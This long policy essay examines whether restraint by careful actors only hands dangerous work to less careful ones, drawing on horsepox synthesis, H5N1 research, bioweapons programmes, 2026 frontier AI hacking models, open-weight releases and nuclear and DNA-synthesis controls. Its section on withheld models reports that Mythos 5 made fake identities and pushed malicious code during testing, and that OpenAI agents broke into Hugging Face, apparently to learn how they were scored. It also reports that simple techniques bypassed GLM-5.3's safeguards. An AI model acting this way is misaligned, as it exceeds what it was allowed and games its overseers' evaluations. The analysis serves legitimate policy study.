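In March 2017 the American company Tonix announced that it was developing a smallpox vaccine based on horsepox, a virus thought to have been extinct for decades. David Evans and Ryan Noyce of the University of Alberta had recreated the virus for the company, and they published their work in January 2018. Horsepox does not infect people, but it is related to the smallpox virus, which killed hundreds of millions of people in the twentieth century before vaccination eradicated it. Pandora Report's *The Synthesis of Horsepox Virus and the Failure of Dual-Use Research Oversight* (2018) argued that the same techniques could be used to recreate smallpox.

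NTI, a non-profit that works on nuclear and biological threats, pointed out that the horsepox project fell outside American dual-use rules in three ways. A private company paid for it, the work took place in another country, and horsepox was not on the list of agents the rules covered. Pandora Report's *Policy Case Study Synthesis of Horsepox Virus* (2024) concludes that even in the United States, a laboratory following the biosecurity rules as written would not have needed a review. However, its biosafety committee would probably have reviewed the project for the risk of accidents.

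According to ContagionLive's *Mail-Ordering Your Way to Horsepox*, Canadian rules applied regardless of who funded the work, but they left the university to judge the risk. Evans discussed the project with the authorities. The biosecurity scholar Gregory Koblentz thought Canada's rules on dual-use knowledge should have covered it, and other experts said a proper review would not have approved it. A committee at the journal PLOS ONE later considered the dangers of publishing the paper and decided in favour of publication.

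Evans defended the work by saying that "someone had to bite the bullet and do this", Michigan Public reported. He may have been unusually willing to take risks, or he may have thought the benefits were greater than others did. The work was also only partly private. In *Synthetic horsepox viruses and the continuing debate about dual use research* (2018), Noyce and Evans thank Tonix for funding the project and Canadian public agencies for supporting their research over the long term. The project was fairly cheap for Tonix because public money had helped to build the laboratory's expertise.

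Horsepox is a poor matched comparison, because no other team is known to have been ready to recreate the virus and held back. Publicly funded laboratories had already recreated other viruses. Researchers with American military funding announced a synthetic polio virus in 2002, and in 2005 a team that included scientists from the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention reconstructed the 1918 flu virus, which was far more dangerous to people than horsepox.

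### Bird flu in publicly funded laboratories

The most controversial experiments of the period were also done within the system of public funding and review. In 2011 two teams reported that they had altered the H5N1 bird flu virus so that it could spread through the air between ferrets, which researchers use as a rough substitute for people. Ron Fouchier led one team at Erasmus Medical Center in Rotterdam, and Yoshihiro Kawaoka led the other at the University of Wisconsin–Madison. The NIH helped fund both. H5N1 had rarely infected people, but it had killed more than half of the roughly 600 people known to have caught it.

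The work took place in high-containment laboratories after safety reviews that were mainly about preventing accidents. No American policy yet required funders to decide whether the knowledge itself was too dangerous to produce. An American advisory board considered that question only when the papers were ready. In December 2011 it recommended leaving out important details, but in March 2012 it reversed its advice after seeing revised versions, and both papers appeared that year. Flu researchers meanwhile voluntarily paused such experiments for about a year.

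Koblentz thought horsepox posed a more distant risk than mammal-transmissible H5N1, according to ContagionLive's *Synthesizing Biological Threats*. If he is right, well-funded, closely supervised laboratories took the more serious step years earlier. This favours the capability account, because few teams had the equipment, viruses and experience for the work. It also shows that a laboratory can follow every rule and still do something very risky if no rule requires anyone to consider whether the experiment should happen.

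### From a pause to a ban

The US government adopted its first dual-use policy for federally funded research in March 2012, covering 15 agents and seven kinds of experiment. In October 2014, after accidents at federal laboratories, it paused funding for experiments that might make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more dangerous. The pause stopped 21 projects, though NIH later exempted 10. The government lifted the pause in December 2017 and introduced a special review for such research. Fouchier and Kawaoka later received permission to resume their H5N1 work.

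In May 2025, just before a broader policy was due to take effect, President Donald Trump ordered officials to replace it. His order, *Improving the Safety and Security of Biological Research* (2025), told agencies to suspend federal funding for what it called dangerous gain-of-function research, work that could make a pathogen or toxin more harmful in any of seven ways. It also gave officials 180 days to produce a strategy for controlling research done without federal funding, and to propose legislation if they lacked the authority to control it.

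The replacement, the *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), came out in July 2026. It bans federal funding for work that meets the definition of dangerous research, and an independent board will review research that might meet it. Institutions that break the rules can lose their funding and become ineligible for more for up to five years. But the policy leaves privately funded research to a working group, and according to a footnote, stopping all such work in the United States would require a new statute. The government had the same legal problem during the insulin race nearly fifty years earlier.

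| Limit of the American rules | Work that fell outside it | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Method | Genentech's synthetic DNA | NIH's guidelines have covered synthetic DNA since 2013 |
| Listed organisms | Horsepox | A broad definition based on risk has replaced the dual-use list |
| Place | Horsepox, made in Canada | The policy covers foreign research only if federal money supports it |
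| Funding | Horsepox, paid for by Tonix | Institutions with federal life-science funding must report risky private projects; the policy only encourages other laboratories to follow similar rules |

Some other proposals would also leave the funding gap open. NIH's draft biosafety policy, published in August 2026, covers more kinds of hazard than its current guidelines, but compliance is still a condition of NIH awards (NIH, 2026). A Senate bill to create an independent review board would also apply only to federal funding, according to the summary on Congress Docket.

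Critics say the new definition covers too much. It applies to any pathogen, whether or not it could cause a pandemic. Huxiu's *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026) reports that about half of the 40 projects paused in 2025 concerned tuberculosis, which spreads slowly and is treatable. The epidemiologist Marc Lipsitch, who has long wanted stricter oversight, said the policy could be too strict or too lax. The American Society for Microbiology told CIDRAP, in *Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration*, that the country should invest in doing such work safely instead of risking a ban on useful research.

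Agencies were due to issue detailed guidance by mid-November. Harvard Medical School's *Immediate*, a list of policy changes with entries up to that date, still describes the flagged NIH projects as paused until the agency sets its own requirements. A strict policy therefore applies to researchers who depend on NIH, while a company with its own money and no federal ties is largely free to do similar work. If such a company is the first to run an experiment that NIH has refused to fund, that will be good evidence for selection.

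### Did the pauses move work abroad?

The insulin race is a clear case of scientists going abroad because of biosafety rules, though Gilbert's group went to a high-containment laboratory rather than somewhere without rules. The evidence that the 2014 pause sent research abroad is much weaker. There is no good count of experiments that researchers stopped in the United States and restarted elsewhere.

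The most disputed example is the Wuhan Institute of Virology in China, which received NIH money through an American non-profit, EcoHealth Alliance, to study bat coronaviruses. EcoHealth's grant began in June 2014, four months before the pause, and the institute already had its own coronavirus programme, so the grant does not prove some critics' claim that the pause pushed dangerous research there. American money did support the institute's work during the pause. NIH decided that the grant's experiments fell outside the pause, but critics such as the molecular biologist Richard Ebright argue that they were gain-of-function research. Whether a laboratory accident caused the Covid-19 pandemic is a separate question that is also still in dispute.

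Funding rules can also restrain work in other countries. The 2014 pause held up Fouchier's American-funded experiments in the Netherlands as well as Kawaoka's in Wisconsin.

Better evidence comes from stem cell research. In 2001 President George W. Bush limited federal funding for work on human embryonic stem cells. Jeffrey Furman, Fiona Murray and Scott Stern estimated in 2012 that American output in the field then fell 35% to 40% below the expected level. Most of the shortfall came in the first few years. Researchers at elite universities and those with foreign collaborators led the recovery, which suggests that scientists with other sources of support can work around a funding limit. But stem cell research had wide public support and rich private donors, so research on dangerous viruses might not recover in the same way.

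### The Soviet programme and Aum Shinrikyo

Research rules matter little to a state or group that wants biological weapons and is willing to break the law in secret. The Soviet Union was the most capable actor of this kind. President Richard Nixon ended the American biological weapons programme in 1969, and in 1972 the United States and the Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention, which prohibits developing and stockpiling such weapons but does not provide for routine inspections. The Soviet government then expanded its programme, partly through Biopreparat, a network of institutes that presented itself as civilian. The programme eventually employed tens of thousands of people.

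In April 1979 anthrax leaked from a military facility in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. The government blamed contaminated meat. Russia's president, Boris Yeltsin, admitted the military's responsibility in 1992.

This is a reasonably good matched comparison, since both superpowers could make biological weapons and the more accountable one stopped. Fear of a rival also played a part, because some Soviet officials believed the Americans were secretly continuing. But the comparison only covers building weapons. Weak constraints made the Soviet Union more likely to build them but weren't enough to make it deploy them, since it is not known to have used its new weapons in war.

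Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese religious group led by Shoko Asahara, was willing to use the weapons it made. It had thousands of members, a great deal of money and some scientifically trained followers. In the early 1990s it tried several times to attack people with botulinum toxin and anthrax, but is not known to have killed anyone with either. The anthrax it released in Tokyo in 1993 was a harmless vaccine strain. Its attacks with the nerve agent sarin killed 8 people in Matsumoto in 1994 and more than a dozen on the Tokyo subway in 1995.

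Aum was much less constrained than any university or company, but its work with biology failed. Richard Danzig and colleagues, who interviewed former members for *Aum Shinrikyo* (2011), attribute much of this failure to a lack of tacit knowledge, the skill that written instructions do not convey. The philosopher Michael Polanyi, who popularized the idea, observed that "we can know more than we can tell". An experienced microbiologist may notice that something has gone wrong before they can explain how, a skill usually learned by working beside someone else.

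In the early 1970s, the sociologist Harry Collins studied British laboratories trying to copy a new kind of laser. None succeeded from published descriptions alone, and those that did succeed had been in contact with people who already had a working laser.

The Soviet programme had experienced weapons scientists, large institutes and years to train their successors, while Aum had a few partly trained people working in secret under a leader who valued loyalty. In *Barriers to Bioweapons* (2014), Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley argues that secrecy and poor management hampered even the Soviet programme by keeping its scientists from sharing what they knew, much as Hymans found in nuclear programmes.

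A skilled insider faces a much lower barrier. In 2001 someone mailed letters containing anthrax to American journalists and politicians, and five people died. The FBI concluded that the sender was Bruce Ivins, an anthrax specialist at a US Army laboratory, who killed himself before prosecutors could charge him. A scientific review in 2011 found that the laboratory evidence alone could not prove where the anthrax came from. If the FBI was right, the attacker came from one of the most closely regulated workplaces in the field, because that was where people with the skill worked.

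Experts disagree about how much skill is still needed. After Evans described his horsepox work to the World Health Organization in 2016, the WHO reported that it had not required exceptional knowledge, much money or much time. DiEuliis, Berger and Gronvall, in *Biosecurity Implications for the Synthesis of Horsepox, an Orthopoxvirus*, judged that such experiments would remain technically difficult even after publication, which would limit misuse by some actors. Inglesby (2018), in *Horsepox and the need for a new norm*, worried that publication would make it easier to recreate smallpox. Evans's team had long experience with related viruses, so the work might not have been as easy for a group like Aum.

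### Whether AI lowers the barrier

AI models can now answer many questions that people once took to an experienced colleague. In 2025 Jasper Götting and colleagues published the *Virology Capabilities Test*, a set of questions about practical laboratory problems that are hard to answer by searching the internet. Expert virologists scored 22% on questions in their own specialities, while OpenAI's o3 model scored 44% on the test. At least some of the knowledge that seemed tacit can therefore be put into words.

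Answering questions is different from doing laboratory work. In the summer of 2025, Shen Zhou Hong and colleagues ran a randomised trial with 153 people who had little laboratory experience. Half could use AI models and the internet, and the others could use only the internet. Over eight weeks they attempted a series of laboratory tasks relevant to working with viruses. About 5% of the AI group (four people) completed the core sequence, compared with about 7% of the others (five people). These numbers are too small to reveal anything but a very large effect.

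The AI group did better on four of the five tasks, though none of the differences was statistically significant. Combining the results, the researchers estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.7 to 2.6. A gain of that size could matter in a long project. If someone has a 30% chance of completing each of five independent steps, the chance of completing all five is about 0.2%. If the chance for each step rises to 42%, the chance of completing all five rises to 1.3%, which is still small but more than five times as high.

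The trial tested models from mid-2025, and the best models of late 2026 are far more capable. The trial is fairly good evidence that AI had not yet turned most beginners into competent virologists, but weak evidence about what beginners could do now. AI may also help people with some training, whom the trial did not test, more than it helps beginners. Groups like Aum have so far been willing but not skilled enough, so if the work came to require even modestly less skill, differences in how constrained actors are would matter more.

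## When a careful developer holds back: frontier AI in 2026

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude AI models, announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model it considered too dangerous to release to the public. The model could find flaws in software and write exploits (working attacks on those flaws) with little human help. Anthropic gave about 50 organisations access so that they could repair important software before criminals had a similar tool. If one developer's restraint only changes who releases first, a rival should soon have offered the public a similar ability, probably with weaker safeguards.

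Strictly speaking, Anthropic did deploy the model, because its partners were using it on real software, but it held back public access. The relevant lag therefore runs from 7 April to the day the public could use something comparable.

### From Mythos to Fable

Anthropic also published a 244-page model card, a document describing the model's abilities and risks. According to *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries*, the company had never before published one for a model it was not selling.

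The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested the model independently. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* describes The Last Ones, a simulated attack on a company network. The attack has 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. Mythos Preview was the first model to finish it, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. It completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6. The simulated network had no defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms, so AISI could not say whether the model could break into a well-defended one.

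Anthropic expected another company to take six to 18 months to release a model with similar abilities, according to Axios' *OpenAI isn't far behind Mythos' hacking powers* (2026). It took less than a month. On 30 April, AISI reported that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had completed the same attack in 2 of 10 attempts. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* puts GPT-5.5's success rate on AISI's expert-level tasks at 71.4%, slightly above Mythos Preview's 68.6%. Willison (2026), a software developer who writes about AI, pointed out that GPT-5.5 was already generally available.

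Anthropic may still have been ahead. In May, AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported that a newer version of Mythos Preview had finished The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts, compared with 3 of 10 for GPT-5.5. With so few attempts, the difference could be chance. The newer Mythos Preview also finished a second simulated attack that no model had completed before.

Anthropic withheld its model from the public, while OpenAI released one with strict guardrails and gave only vetted defenders access to versions with fewer restrictions. The two companies disagreed about whether such guardrails were good enough. On 22 May, Anthropic wrote in *Project Glasswing* (2026) that nobody, itself included, had safeguards strong enough to prevent severe misuse of such models.

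Eighteen days later, on 9 June, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* explains that Fable 5 has the same underlying model as Claude Mythos 5, the successor to Mythos Preview. The system passes requests about certain topics in hacking, biology or chemistry to a weaker model, Opus 4.8, along with some requests that could help a rival copy the model. Anthropic said it had deliberately made these filters too broad, so they would also divert some legitimate work. It gave Mythos 5, with some of the safeguards lifted, to a small group of defenders and infrastructure providers.

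Anthropic kept this class of model from the public for nine weeks. It says it ended the wait because it had built and tested better safeguards, and the filters do look more cautious than a hurried release would need. But by then GPT-5.5 had been on sale for more than a month, so waiting did less good and put Anthropic at a greater disadvantage. The timing fits both better safeguards and competitive pressure.

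### How long the gap lasted

| Model and developer | When the public could use it | Time since 7 April | Safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, OpenAI | By 30 April | Less than one month | Guardrails on the public version, freer versions for vetted defenders |
| Fable 5, Anthropic | 9 June | Two months | Risky requests go to a weaker model |
| Kimi K3, Moonshot AI | 16 July, with open weights planned for later that month | Just over three months | Did not stop testers' offensive tasks |
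| GLM-5.3, Z.ai | Weights due at the end of August, two weeks after the announcement | Almost five months | Easy to bypass, and users can remove them |

Google is missing because it is hard to say when its models reached this level of hacking ability. Anthropic said in June that Fable 5 outscored Google's models on every benchmark it compared, but such a general comparison does not show when Google's models reached that level.

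The two Chinese models in the table are open-weight, so anyone can download, run and modify their parameters. The developer of a closed model can monitor its users, ban some of them or withdraw the model, but the developer of an open-weight model can do none of these things once people have copied it.

Testers usually measure how far open-weight models lag behind closed ones by finding the closed model with the same score and comparing release dates. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* did this with 70 short hacking tasks. Z.ai's GLM-5.2, whose weights came out in June 2026, matched closed models released four months earlier. On The Last Ones, it got about as far as a model nearly seven months older. In 2025 the gap had been six to ten months. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) also judged GLM-5.2 about as good at hacking as Opus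 4.6, which was released in February.

None of those earlier models was as good as Mythos Preview, though, and AISI warned that its result did not predict when open-weight models would make the same jump. Kimi K3 made part of that jump in July. According to the *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), K3 finished The Last Ones once in ten attempts and reached step 17 on average, while the best American models reached step 28.5. In a separate test with 41 flaws in the software that runs web pages in Chrome, K3 never achieved the most serious result, running its own code on the target. The best models did so for 20 flaws on average.

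Whether GLM-5.3 closed the rest of the gap depends on the measure. Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026), researchers at Anthropic, think it largely did. In *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, they found that it could build complete exploits on its own, as Mythos Preview could, and that simple techniques got past its safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time. The same techniques failed against Claude models with their safeguards on. Anthropic competes with Z.ai and had predicted this, so it had reasons to stress the similarity. In *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, Barry uses an index from the research group Epoch AI, on which GLM-5.3 matched the best closed models of six to seven months earlier. GLM-5.3 was announced in August, so those models date from January or February, before Mythos Preview existed.

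Less than a month after Anthropic held back Mythos, OpenAI released a model with similar abilities and some working safeguards. OpenAI was about as capable as Anthropic and worked under the same laws, but it seems to have had more confidence in its guardrails. This resembles the unilateralist's curse, in which the actor with the most optimistic estimate decides what happens, more than a reckless firm overtaking a careful one.

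The release of model weights fits the selection claim better. Anthropic and OpenAI could have published their weights in the spring but did not. The first developers to publish the weights of a model close to theirs were less capable but also less constrained. Safety only partly explains why Anthropic and OpenAI held back, because they earn their money by selling access and would lose much of it if customers could download the models.

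### What defenders did with the time

By 22 May Anthropic's partners had found more than 10,000 flaws that they considered serious. Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws in version 150 of its Firefox browser, over ten times as many as it had found in version 148 with Opus 4.6. In June Anthropic extended access to about 150 more organisations (Anthropic, *Expanding Project Glasswing*, 2026).

Repairs to open-source software, which volunteers often maintain, went much more slowly. Mythos Preview scanned more than 1,000 open-source projects and flagged 6,202 flaws as serious. By 22 May people had checked 1,752 of these and found that 1,587 were real, of which 1,094 were as serious as the model had estimated. Anthropic had reported 530 serious flaws to maintainers, who had patched 75.

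Anthropic gave three reasons for the low number. Most of the reports were recent, and maintainers normally have 90 days before a flaw becomes public. Some maintainers had probably fixed flaws without announcing it. But maintainers were also overloaded, and a few had asked Anthropic to slow down. Anthropic expected the scan to yield about 3,900 serious flaws. At the pace of roughly the first six weeks, maintainers would have needed about six years to repair them all. The pace should have improved as the deadlines approached. The last 90-day period for flaws reported by 22 May ended on 20 August, shortly before GLM-5.3's weights were due.

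The security expert Bruce Schneier complained in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update* that almost nothing had been patched and that Anthropic would not release enough detail for anyone to check its figures. He also denied that Mythos was better than other models at finding flaws. That is compatible with AISI's results, which mostly concern carrying out attacks rather than finding flaws. Some defenders also did well with weaker tools. Companies used the publicly available Opus 4.7 to patch more than 2,100 flaws in three weeks, mostly because they were repairing their own code and did not have to wait for volunteers.

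A longer lag would therefore have helped mainly where someone had time to write the patches. Funding maintainers might have improved safety as much as holding back for another month.

It is still unclear how much harm the head start prevented. Nathan Lambert, a researcher who supports open models, argued in early autumn that the world would have been "more or less fine" if Mythos had been open-weight in April, because GLM-5.3 had by then been available for over a month and little had changed. At the end of October, in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, Lambert (2026) was less sure. Many serious flaws had come to light in widely used software, and some people were calling the month "Black October". Lambert still thought society would cope, and noted that finding an exploit is only one step in an attack. For example, staff at Epoch AI had used GLM-5.3 to build a web page that could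 take files from a Firefox user's computer, but a criminal would still have to get people to visit it.

Lambert's original argument has a gap. By the time GLM-5.3 arrived, defenders had spent almost five months using Mythos and GPT-5.5 to find and fix flaws. A quiet September is therefore weak evidence of what would have happened if attackers had had such a model in April. The disclosures in October are also ambiguous, because people disclose flaws to get them fixed.

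### Promises that depend on rivals

Developers had already planned for a less careful rival in their safety frameworks, which set out the precautions they will take as their models become more dangerous. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework of April 2025 lets the company reduce its safeguards if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable ones. OpenAI must first confirm that this has happened and judge that reducing them would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It must also announce the change publicly and keep its safeguards "at a level more protective than the other AI developer".

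Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy has contained a similar provision since October 2024. If a rival passed a dangerous threshold without adequate protection, Anthropic wrote, "we might decide to lower the Required Safeguards". Until Version 3, published in February 2026, Anthropic also promised to stop training more powerful models if it could not make them safe enough. The new version commits it to delaying development only if it is leading the race and sees a significant risk of catastrophe, and separates what the company will do alone from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic argues that if one developer paused while others continued, the "developers with the weakest protections would set the pace". Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, told *Time* that commitments by one company made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead".

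This argument uses the selection claim as a reason for a careful developer to promise less. It holds that once a dangerous ability is freely available, a second source adds little risk. Suppose a downloadable model creates a 2% chance each year of a disastrous attack, and an equally capable closed model without safeguards might raise this to 2.2%. Removing the closed model's safeguards would then add little risk and might keep a more responsible company in business.

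But the argument works only if the two models are about equally capable. If the closed model is six months more advanced, it could enable attacks that the open one can't, and the risk might rise to 5%. As long as open-weight models trail by several months, OpenAI should find it hard to meet its own condition about overall risk. The requirement to stay more protective than the rival also stops two developers from undercutting each other indefinitely, although it lets the less careful one set the minimum.

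GLM-5.3 was the sort of release these provisions anticipate, and neither company responded by dropping its safeguards. Fasano and colleagues tested Claude models with working safeguards a month after GLM-5.3's weights were due. OpenAI's newest models also had safeguards in December, when AISI had to test the models with them switched off to measure their full ability. Anthropic's decision to withhold Mythos Preview in April also fits the February policy, because a company that thinks it is ahead loses less by waiting than one that is level with its rivals. In the racing model of Armstrong and colleagues, the size of a leader's lead likewise limits how much safety it can maintain.

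### What buyers want

In 2026 the US government replaced Anthropic, a cautious AI supplier, within a few hours, the quickest such replacement that year. In January Pete Hegseth, the US defense secretary, had told the Pentagon to require AI suppliers to permit any lawful use of their models. Anthropic, whose models the military was already using on classified networks, refused to allow their use for mass surveillance of Americans or fully autonomous weapons. On 27 February President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, and Hegseth said he would declare the company a risk to the military's supply chain, a label that also affects what defense contractors can use.

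Elon Musk's xAI had agreed to the Pentagon's terms for classified work earlier that week, and OpenAI announced its own agreement on the evening of Trump's order. In May the Pentagon announced agreements with several other suppliers, including Google, Microsoft and Amazon. Anthropic went to court, and in March a federal judge in California temporarily blocked the government's measures. In April, however, an appeals court in Washington refused to suspend a related order while it considered the case.

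The Pentagon punished one supplier for keeping limits on how its models could be used, but it may not have found another without them. OpenAI said its agreement also ruled out mass domestic surveillance and the use of its models to direct autonomous weapons. After critics questioned the wording, the company negotiated clearer language on surveillance, and its chief executive, Sam Altman, admitted the deal had "looked opportunistic and sloppy". Much of the dispute was over whether a company or the government should decide what counts as acceptable use.

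The government also wanted Anthropic to show more restraint with other users. Axios reported in May that the White House had urged the company not to give more organisations access to Mythos. By June, Anthropic was deploying Mythos 5 in collaboration with the government, which had earlier tried to stop using its products.

Private companies seem to care more about price. On 20 November 2026 the Republican chairs of two US House committees published a report on American firms that use Chinese open-weight models. According to *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke from House chairmen* (The Record, 2026), they found that start-ups and large companies were adopting the models because they are cheap, work well and are easy to customise. Their examples included Airbnb, DoorDash and the maker of the coding tool Cursor. The chairs consider this a security risk and warn that removing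 the models later would take years.

In AISI's tests, one long run of a simulated attack cost about $85 with Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, another Chinese model. On tasks that Opus 4.6 and GLM-5.2 both always solved, the cost per task was $15.17 with Opus 4.6 and $6.12 with GLM-5.2. GLM-5.2's quality was close enough for many purposes. *Top Agentic Performance, Low Cost* reports that it came third, behind two Anthropic models, in a test of writing business documents such as spreadsheets and presentations.

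Buyers also value owning a copy of a model because they can keep their data on their own computers, and nobody can change the model or take it away. This mattered in June, when Anthropic suspended Fable 5 after the US government restricted it, and Z.ai launched GLM-5.2 a day later. A firm that wants this control may have no interest in hacking, but the same control lets criminals remove the model's safeguards.

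Some customers want weaker safeguards. Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026) reports that hackers on Russian-language forums were discussing how easily they could get GLM-5.2 to help them. Legitimate security researchers also need models that will attack software, so OpenAI and Anthropic offer less restricted versions to people they have vetted. In June, Axios' *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate* (2026) reported that OpenAI had made its specialised security model more permissive, and that the model beat Mythos 5 on important benchmarks.

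The House chairs cite firms that want cheap coding and customer service tools, so low price and control probably explain most of the demand. One could test this by offering ordinary firms the same model at the same price, with and without safeguards, and seeing which they chose. Price alone would still favor less careful developers if they could charge less by spending less on safety. But safety spending is unlikely to explain a gap as large as the one between $85 and $1.19, and cheaper design and thinner profit margins must account for much of it.

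### Withheld but still in use

A model withheld from the public can still affect the outside world. The public had no access to Mythos 5 when AISI evaluated how dangerous it was in July, but during the evaluation the model created fake identities and submitted malicious code on GitHub, a website where programmers share software. Arghire (2026), in *Mythos 5 Ignored Real-World Harm in July Attack*, reports that Anthropic described the behaviour as severe.

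In the same month, OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a cybersecurity evaluation. METR, an independent evaluator, found in an August 2026 investigation that hundreds of agents had taken part and that their main motive seemed to be learning how the evaluation scored them.

These incidents complicate the idea of a cautious developer that waits while others go ahead. A company that delays a public launch may still run its most powerful model thousands of times to test it, do research or serve partners. The risk then depends on how well the company isolates those runs, and that is harder for outsiders to check than whether a product is on sale.

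### How far staged access has spread

The developers with the most elaborate safeguards still make the strongest models. On 1 December, *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (AISI, 2026) reported that two OpenAI models had solved AISI's hardest simulated attack in every run they completed. An earlier OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, had failed every time. The simulated network had stronger security than The Last Ones and, unlike it, no weaknesses planted by the testers.

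That is evidence against the view that a developer must neglect safety to stay in front. The earlier two-team calculation would also predict this result in a field where skill and resources matter far more than the time saved by skipping precautions. Training a leading model takes enormous computing power, and safeguards are a small part of the work. Catching up can be much cheaper. Z.ai's model card for *GLM-5.3* says the model has the same base as GLM-5.2 and that all its gains came from further training. In about two months, that training more than doubled the model's scores on tests of exploiting flaws, and the card says its hacking ability "developed faster than we expected".

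Z.ai showed some caution too. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that the company delayed the release of the weights for two weeks to test and strengthen its controls. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* reports that selected security partners had access first, and contrasts this temporary measure with the lasting registration rules at OpenAI and Anthropic. Z.ai also added systems to screen requests and monitor the model's work. But Baptista and Chen reported that it presented the launch as a challenge to Mythos and argued that small security teams and open-source developers should have such tools too. The argument has some force, because open-source developers had written few patches by May.

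Anthropic's example may have encouraged Z.ai to release its model in stages, but it can't explain OpenAI's access programme for vetted defenders, which OpenAI introduced in February, two months before Anthropic announced Mythos. Developers may have reached the same conclusion independently once their models became good at hacking.

Staged access to an open-weight model only delays the point at which its developer loses control of it. Two weeks is long enough to find some problems but much too short to fix the world's software. If open-weight models remain four to seven months behind, then by the middle of 2027 anyone may be able to download one that can do what OpenAI's models did in AISI's December test.

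## Measures that limit who can act

Everyone who can download and run a dangerous model decides separately how to use it. Governments can try to limit how many actors can make such decisions, either by controlling something they all need or by requiring permission. Governments can also stop actors from avoiding a rule by moving abroad or using private money.

The effect of limiting who can act depends on which actors are excluded. In the earlier example, five actors consider a harmful step (V = −1), and one of them tolerates more risk than the others, so someone acts 75% of the time. Removing one of the four careful actors lowers that to 70%, while removing the risk-tolerant one lowers it to 50%.

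### Nuclear materials

A nuclear bomb needs plutonium or highly enriched uranium, and making either takes a large, expensive plant. The International Atomic Energy Agency treats 8 kilograms of plutonium as roughly enough for one bomb. Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty, in force since 1970, states without nuclear weapons promise not to acquire them, and they declare their nuclear material to the agency. Its inspectors check the declarations against their own measurements and use seals and cameras to detect tampering between visits.

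Exporting countries restrict sales of sensitive nuclear equipment. They tightened these controls after India exploded a nuclear device in 1974 with plutonium from a reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful use.

In March 1963 President John F. Kennedy said that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons in the 1970s. A Pentagon study that year named eight countries that could probably make them within ten years: Canada, China, India, Israel, Italy, Japan, Sweden and West Germany. Only China, India and Israel built them. Nine countries have nuclear weapons today: those three, the United States, Russia, Britain, France, Pakistan and North Korea. South Africa built six bombs and dismantled them around 1990.

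The gap between the 25 nuclear states forecast and the nine that exist is a poor measure of what the controls achieved, because the forecasts may have been wrong from the start. *Predicting Proliferation* (Yusuf, 2009) found persistent errors in forecasts throughout the nuclear era, mostly on the pessimistic side. Pelopidas (2011) argued that the metaphor of "proliferation" had biased how American experts interpreted nuclear history since at least the 1960s.

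Some countries that could have built nuclear weapons also had their own reasons not to. American intelligence was already trying to judge whether countries wanted a bomb as well as whether they could build one, according to the National Security Archive (2005). Burr's *Questions Pondered by State Department Intelligence in Recently Declassified Reports* includes a report on whether Sweden would go nuclear. Sweden had worked on a bomb for years but largely gave up the idea before the treaty took effect. West Germany and Japan had American protection, so they had less need for a bomb and more to lose by defying the United States.

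Scholars disagree about how much controls have limited the spread of nuclear weapons. Matthew Fuhrmann and Yonatan Lupu found in 2016 that joining the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty made states less likely to pursue nuclear weapons, even after accounting for the fact that states with little interest in them were more likely to join. Nicholas Miller argued in 2014 that the threat of American sanctions works mostly by deterring states from ever starting a programme, so looking only at sanctioned countries understates its effect. But Scott Kemp reviewed the history of uranium centrifuges in 20 countries and concluded in 2014 that nearly any state could build basic ones without help. If he is right, most countries without nuclear weapons lack them more because they don't want them than because they can't build them.

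Controls on nuclear technology have probably done more to slow determined states than to stop the many others that never tried to build weapons. The later nuclear weapons programmes that Hymans studied took more than twice as long as the early ones, though he blames bad management for much of the delay.

International Atomic Energy Agency inspectors can miss nuclear activities that a state does not declare, as they did in Iraq before 1991. The Pakistani engineer A. Q. Khan took centrifuge designs from the Netherlands in the 1970s and later sold the technology to Libya, Iran and North Korea. The agency spends only about €150 million a year on verification, but the Non-Proliferation Treaty is politically contentious because it lets five states keep nuclear weapons that it denies to the rest.

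### DNA synthesis

Companies that make DNA to order can also limit who gets dangerous sequences, because many laboratories buy from them instead of making their own DNA. A company that screens its orders compares each requested sequence with those of dangerous organisms and checks that the customer has a legitimate reason for ordering it.

Most screening of DNA orders is voluntary. Members of an industry group, the International Gene Synthesis Consortium, have screened orders since 2009 and have long said that they hold about 80% of the world's capacity. That figure is old and comes from the industry. Even if it is right, a fifth of capacity is outside the group, and a buyer needs only one supplier. Companies that screen can also miss dangerous orders. In a 2023 test, researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology placed disguised orders for pieces of the 1918 flu virus with 38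 suppliers, and 36 shipped the DNA.

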